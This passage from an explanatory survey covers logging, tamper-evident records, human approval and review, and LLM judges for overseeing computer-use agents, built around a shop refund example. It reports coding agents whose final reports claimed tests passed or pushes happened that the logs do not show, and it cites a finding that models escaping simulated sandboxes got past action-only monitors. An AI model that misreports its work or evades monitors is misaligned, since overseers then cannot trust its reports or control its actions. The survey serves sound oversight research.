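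A log of tool calls, by contrast, records each operation precisely but omits what an employee would have seen on the page. Suppose the order page displays a banner saying that the customer has accepted a replacement, but `get_order` doesn't return that information. The log then shows a valid $40 refund for the right order, with no sign that it was a mistake. Screenshots from an agent issuing the same refund through the screen would include the banner, even if the agent ignored it. Storing the complete reply to `get_order` at least lets an auditor establish what the agent knew.

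Captions written by a model can also be wrong. The model writes Google's `intent` caption before the click, so it describes a planned action. If the click lands one row too low, the entry may still read "Refund order 1042" although the money went to another customer. Google publishes no figures on how often the captions match what happened, so it is safer to use them for searching the log than as evidence. A harness that also stores the element under the pointer could compare it with the caption and flag entries where they don't match.

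Bindschaedler and colleagues record only the action the model proposed, not its reasoning. They argue that reasoning text varies between models and versions and can raise privacy and contractual problems.

### Private data in screenshots

The tool-call entry contains one order number and one amount. A screenshot of the same step may also contain the customer's address, other customers' orders, and a private message that arrived while the agent was working. A log with an image before and after each of 30 steps contains 60 images, any of which could include this kind of extra information.

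Removing the screenshots protects people's privacy but makes a coordinate log much less useful. In the fuller entry above, the amount could be read only from an image, so without images the auditor can't apply the $50 rule. Recording keystrokes would restore some of the information but also capture passwords. *Work2Skill*'s recorder leaves full keystroke capture off by default and records only that typing occurred, so its default record would omit the amount too.

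Copilot Studio has an option to store detailed logs without screenshots, but Microsoft notes that the agent's ordinary transcripts still include them. Microsoft's *Supercharge Your Agents with Computer Use in Copilot Studio* states that only the agent's owner can open the screenshots in the agent's history. This limits who can see a customer's address, but the shop's accountant would have to ask the owner for them.

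Nian and colleagues acknowledge that a complete log can conflict with privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which bars organisations from collecting more personal data than they need. They suggest recording selectively, blacking out sensitive parts and encrypting the rest, but they don't establish which of these would leave enough evidence for an audit.

In Agent Flight Recorder, each entry can have its own encryption key. An auditor investigating three refunds out of a thousand would receive three keys and could read only those three entries. Each batch also has a key from which anyone holding it can derive the key to every entry in that batch, so the protection depends on the shop withholding the batch key, which a court might order it to hand over.

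### Tamper-evident records

Someone who has caused a bad refund may want to change the log afterwards. Software can make such changes detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if a single character does. Each entry $e_i$ includes the code of the one before it:

$$e_i.\text{prev} = H(e_{i-1}).$$

If somebody edits an amount from 400 to 40, the code stored in the next entry no longer matches. An intruder could recalculate all the later codes, so it helps to keep copies of some of them where the intruder can't reach.

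Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on a simulated log of 10,000 events, with each kind of tampering at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because there was no later entry to check it against. Adding one combined code for every 100 entries exposed those too. The researchers also had to publish the combined codes on a public blockchain to catch an operator who keeps two internally consistent logs and shows them to different people. The complete system added about 48 microseconds to a typical event, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model takes to choose an action.

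If a company only wants to check its own agent, copying the codes to separate storage that nobody can overwrite is probably enough. Publishing them matters more when two companies disagree and neither trusts the other's records.

None of this guarantees that the entries are true or complete. An intruder who controls the agent's machine can write false entries from then on, and an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. The shop can look for missing entries by checking its payment records for refunds from the agent's account that don't appear in the log.

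## How people and automated judges review an agent's work

An employee can review the refund before the agent presses Refund, while the agent works, or after it reports that it has finished. In interviews with 17 software developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) found all three kinds of review. They also found developers overseeing the agent earlier, by setting limits in advance or working out the plan with it.

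Most user studies of review vary the approval procedure or the trace, not the agent's interface, so they give only indirect evidence on whether a tool call is easier to review than a click. Tests of automated judges give more direct evidence, because researchers can show a judge the same run once as an accessibility tree and once as a screenshot.

### Approving an action

An approval prompt pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses its next action. For the refund, the harness might display either of these:

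```
Allow create_refund(order_id=1042, amount=40.00)?
Allow left_click [910, 455]?
```

The employee can compare the tool call with the customer's request, but can't judge the click without a screenshot. This difference follows from what the approval prompts contain. However, the studies below mostly concern coding agents, whose approval prompts show shell commands.

A reviewer can read a command and still not know what it will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files or had a flaw that would let them. User review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 (including some of the 80) the approval prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script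 contains. A request to press a button labelled "Confirm" also doesn't show what pressing it will do.

The 80 reports don't measure the risk of switching off approval, because people rarely report runs in which nothing went wrong. User review was also seldom the only cause. Zhong and colleagues faulted the model in 168 reports and the harness in 218.

Users often switch approval off because there are too many prompts, sometimes hundreds in a session. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. 48% said they read requests carefully, while 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are people's own accounts, so they probably review requests less carefully than they say. But 77% said they looked harder at the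 riskier requests, those to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

Salerno and colleagues cite a figure of 93% for the share of Claude Code's prompts that users approve. A careful reviewer would approve about as many if 93% of the requests were harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. A better test includes actions that people should refuse. Salerno and colleagues describe such a test by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants decided on each action themselves, relied on a model to review it, or wrote their own rules beforehand. The rules blocked fewer overreaching actions than either alternative, and a person had explicitly approved most of the overreach. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make those decisions when they were busiest.

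*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that sending too many actions for approval can make an agent less safe. Suppose an employee can properly check 20 requests a day and the agent sends 200. If the employee can't tell which ones matter, a request for a bad refund has a 10% chance of being checked properly. An attacker could exploit this by making the agent send many harmless requests before a harmful one.

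Fewer prompts help only if they come at the right point. Zhu and Cai note that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong argument in a later step. The plan "Look up the order and refund it" reads the same whether the refund is $40 or $400. The shop would do better with one prompt immediately before payment, showing the order, the amount and any refunds already issued. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets the operator choose who receives the agent's confirmation requests, so the prompt could go to someone who knows the refund policy.

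Zhong and colleagues tried replacing most permission prompts with a review at the end. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes in a separate area and lists the changed files, and the user accepts or discards the changes. It still asks before the agent reads a sensitive file, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the harm in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision, but the test didn't measure whether users would have rejected them.

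The same idea would work for refunds only if the shop's server could hold them as drafts. An employee could then release the day's refunds from one list, whichever interface the agent used to create them.

### Watching and taking over

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works. But watching every step uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that displays a live browser beside a list of the agent's actions and lets the user take over. Eight of the 12 people in their first study wanted to do something else while the slow agent worked.

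Someone who looks away while an agent works can easily miss an important step. One task was to compare the price of annual passes and daily tickets for the Seattle Aquarium, which charges Washington State residents a different price. The agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants noticed, one because of a question from Magentic-UI and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

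*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how the user and agent divided the work and in how closely the user stayed involved. Strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered a problematic action than whether they corrected it once it was visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people's success at stopping such actions didn't improve as much.

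In the shop, agreeing on a plan might keep the agent from taking the refund amount from the customer's complaint. If the agent typed 400 anyway, the employee would still have to notice the mistake. Participants' accounts suggested that having a stop button was not enough, and that they stepped in when they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement. No strategy scored best on all of the participants' ratings.

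This plausibly matters for interfaces, though Chen and colleagues didn't test it. A harness can mark the risky moment more easily when it is a single refund call than when it is part of a stream of typing and clicking.

Taking over may be easier with a screen-based agent. The employee sees the half-completed form and can correct the amount with the mouse and keyboard. If the agent works through tool calls, there may be no open page, so the employee first has to find the order and work out what the agent has done. Some Magentic-UI participants wanted to do more than accept or reject an action. They asked to be able to suggest an alternative, or to return to the step with the error, change it and let the agent continue from there.

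Over time, people may lose the skills they need to intervene. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an agent weakens the skills needed to oversee it, especially for rare events. For example, an employee who hasn't issued a refund by hand for a year may not notice when one is unusual.

### Reading the agent's own report

When a run ends, the employee usually reads the agent's final message first. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with the logs of 5,115 coding sessions. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. Messages were only slightly sparser in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code, so a sparse message is not a useful sign that the code needs changing.

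The median session had 59 actions, so a short report has to leave most of them out. Claims that no action supports are more worrying than these omissions. In one session, the agent reported that all tests passed, but the log contained only searches through the test files. In another, it reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but it had never run the push command.

When an agent departed from its original plan, the reports also tended to lean towards describing that plan. For example, an agent that planned to refund $40 but typed 400 might report a $40 refund. It is unknown whether this happens with agents that use a screen. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich considered GUI-Odyssey, a collection of screen-control recordings, but it stores actions and coordinates without any of the agent's own text.

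### Three studies of a finished run

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI's trace, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants gave the agent three tasks at the same time and could intervene as they liked. Working with the agent, they got the pizza order wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipe collection wrong in five of ten, and the aquarium price comparison wrong in ten of twelve.

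The one failure with the pizza is the clearest case of a trace misleading a reviewer. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser's cart held only two. Looking at the cart page would have revealed the mistake, as would a tool that returned the cart's contents from the shop's server. The log contained the agent's account of its actions, which nothing had checked against the cart.

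For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter ways to present a finished run:

- **Flowchart** showed the agent's main actions in order.
- **Citation** explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots.
- **Specification** listed what a correct answer required, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what it had assumed.

Participants judged whether the agent's answers were correct.

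| Design | Wrong answers caught | All answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. That may be why the flowchart, which showed the process most prominently, did worst. An agent can search for the order, open it, type an amount and press Refund in a sensible sequence and still pay the wrong customer. But each design had its own three tasks, so some of the difference may be due to easier tasks. The specification also took the longest to review.

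The third study was better designed. Twelve new participants each reviewed some finished runs with the original trace and others with a new one, and the researchers balanced the tasks between the two traces. The new trace combined the specification with the full list of actions. Clicking a requirement took the reviewer to the relevant text and highlighted the evidence in the screenshot.

| | Original trace | Redesigned trace |
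|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that reviewers caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with both the original and the redesigned trace, so the whole gain came from two correct answers that reviewers of the original trace had rejected.

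Reviewers found errors about 40 seconds faster, but with so few people the confidence interval for that effect includes zero. The rise in confidence among people who missed an error is slightly better supported, with an interval that just excludes zero. It is also more worrying, because a confident reviewer has less reason to look again.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that green check marks may have contributed. They wrote the annotations by hand from the agent's reasoning, so a requirement got a check mark even when the agent was wrong to think it had been met. In the shop, the software could instead hold back the check mark until it has read the refund from the payment record. That would depend more on access to the record than on the layout of the trace, and the study didn't test it.

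Participants could also use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the traces. An employee with fifty refunds to check wouldn't have time to redo each one.

### Staying alert

In the Magentic-UI studies, people knew that their job was to find errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people stay alert when an agent usually appears to succeed. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two it wrote faulty code that failed the automatic checks, and in two it wrote faulty code that passed them. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

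Participants fixed the silent fault in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though they presumably spent some of the extra time repairing it. More experienced programmers did better, but more experienced users of AI agents did not.

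A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty. The result remained significant after adjusting for difficulty, but a larger study could easily find a smaller effect.

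Activity is a poor measure of whether a reviewer is paying attention. Typing speed, mouse movement and heart rate didn't distinguish people who resolved a fault from those who missed it. Those who succeeded spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. A company that counts clicks in its review software could mistake a careful reviewer for an idle one.

In a refund task, a silent fault would be a "Refund issued" message for the wrong order. The results suggest that software should turn such errors into visible failures where possible, for example by comparing the server's record with the original request.

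### Judges that read trees or screenshots

A language model can also review finished runs, and it doesn't get tired. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 12 such judges agreed with experts, who had labelled 1,302 runs by web agents as successes or failures. One judge design could receive the final page as either an accessibility tree or a screenshot, so the paper provides one of the few direct comparisons of the two formats for review.

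In the table, precision is the share of the judge's passes that were real successes, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge passed.

| Judge's model | Tree: precision / recall | Screenshot: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% / 81.6% | 69.4% / 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% / 83.1% | 68.1% / 80.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.5% / 86.1% | 64.5% / 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% / 89.8% | 64.5% / 86.1% |

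With the tree, all four models recognised more of the successful runs. Precision hardly depended on the format and never reached 70%, so more than three in ten of the runs that a judge passed had failed. Giving GPT-4o mini both formats didn't help. Its precision was 62.1% with both and 60.7% with neither. Seeing the final page, in either format, apparently did little to help judges catch failures.

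The judges also had to spot harmful side effects, such as an unwanted purchase. GPT-4o mini caught 71% of them when given the tree and 32% when given the screenshot. In both cases, more than 90% of its warnings were false, so an employee would soon learn to ignore them.

These models are old, and the judges received only the last page. If an agent refunded order 1024 by mistake and then refunded order 1042, the last page might show no sign of the mistake. A judge that receives the actions without the pages can miss other problems. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that when recent models were told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, they more often got past a monitor that received only their actions.

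Later judges use the screenshots from the whole run. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe one called the Universal Verifier, which works roughly as follows:

1. It writes a list of criteria from the task alone, before it receives anything about the run.
2. It rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keeps the most relevant ones.
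3. It extracts the evidence from those screenshots and scores each criterion. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the screenshot counts.
4. It makes a separate pass to look for side effects that nobody requested.
5. It gives one score for how well the agent worked and another for whether the user got the intended result.

The last step distinguishes an agent that made a mistake from one that did everything right but was blocked by a login page. The third step should help with a case like the pizza order, provided the agent opened the cart and the harness kept the screenshot.

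Rosset and colleagues report that the verifier passed between 1% and 8% of failed runs, compared with at least 22% for WebJudge and at least 45% for WebVoyager, two older judges. The verifier also used a newer model, so the difference isn't due to design alone. *EVIDENT* (2026) isolates one part of the design more cleanly by using the same judge and the same runs. It found 58% to 72% agreement with people when the judge received raw screenshots, and 89% to 97% when software first extracted the relevant evidence from them. How a judge receives the screenshots can therefore matter far more than the choice between tree and screenshot did in AgentRewardBench.

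### Judges that read the application's records

A judge that relies on screenshots cannot recover information that never appeared on the screen. *WindowsWorld* (2026) found generally good agreement between a screenshot judge and two human reviewers, but the judge sometimes passed a step because the action seemed to work while another window covered the real result. It also marked steps as failed when the agent had completed them and then hidden the result by switching windows.

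A program that reads the application's stored data avoids this. In *OpenComputer* (2026), such a program agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks, while a language model that could request more screenshots agreed on 95. To check a refund, the program would query all refunds on order 1042. This check works the same way for every agent interface.

A program that checks an agent's work has to check the right thing. *VeriCUA* (2026) compared a screenshot judge with model-generated checks. On OSWorld, the screenshot judge wrongly passed 27.9% of failed runs, and the generated checks passed only slightly fewer, 25.9%. A third method, which inspected the application before writing its checks, passed failed runs at roughly a quarter of the rate of the generated checks. A check written without knowledge of a shop's software might confirm that a $40 refund exists but miss a duplicate.

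A checking program can also favour one interface over another. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an audit in which two people reviewed OSWorld-Verified runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found no failures among the runs that the benchmark's scripts had passed, but they agreed that 34 runs the scripts had rejected were successful. In one of these, the agent had finished the task with shell commands instead of the graphical interface. Rejections like this might make agents that write code seem slightly less successful than they are.

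### Choosing what a person should check

With many runs a day, the shop would probably use a judge to decide which ones an employee reads. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 refunds and gets 50 wrong, and the judge performs like the screenshot judge in *VeriCUA*'s OSWorld test, which recognised 75% of successful runs. It would flag about 274 refunds, 36 of them wrong, and pass 726, 14 of them wrong. An employee who checked 274 refunds at random would find only about 14 errors, so using the judge more than doubles the number found. But only one in every seven or eight flagged refunds would be wrong, and people learn to skim when most flags are false alarms.

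A judge can also point the reviewer to the decision that needs attention. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested this on records of coding agents. For one part of the test, they cut off the records of 100 real sessions just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitoring model had to identify the decision the user should check and find the evidence for it.

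Sun and colleagues also built software that organises the record before the monitor reads it. It groups each request with the agent's actions and reply, separates the current task from earlier ones, and keeps a link to the original text. It uses fixed rules, so unlike a written summary, its output can't include invented events. The software helped most of the eight models, but none scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures for these sessions. A reviewer who read only what the monitor selected would miss many of the decisions that users had objected to.

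These monitors review one run at a time. A summary of many runs can also obscure an error that affects a single customer, with a sentence such as "the agent processed 1,000 refunds successfully". If a model writes the summary from the agents' own reports, the summary also repeats their errors and omissions.

For refunds, the shop could avoid much of this by building the summary from its payment records. The summary could list the total paid, every order with more than one refund, every refund above $50, and every case where the agent's report differs from the record, each with a link to the run. An employee could then follow the link from an unusual payment to the steps that led to it, whichever interface the agent had used.
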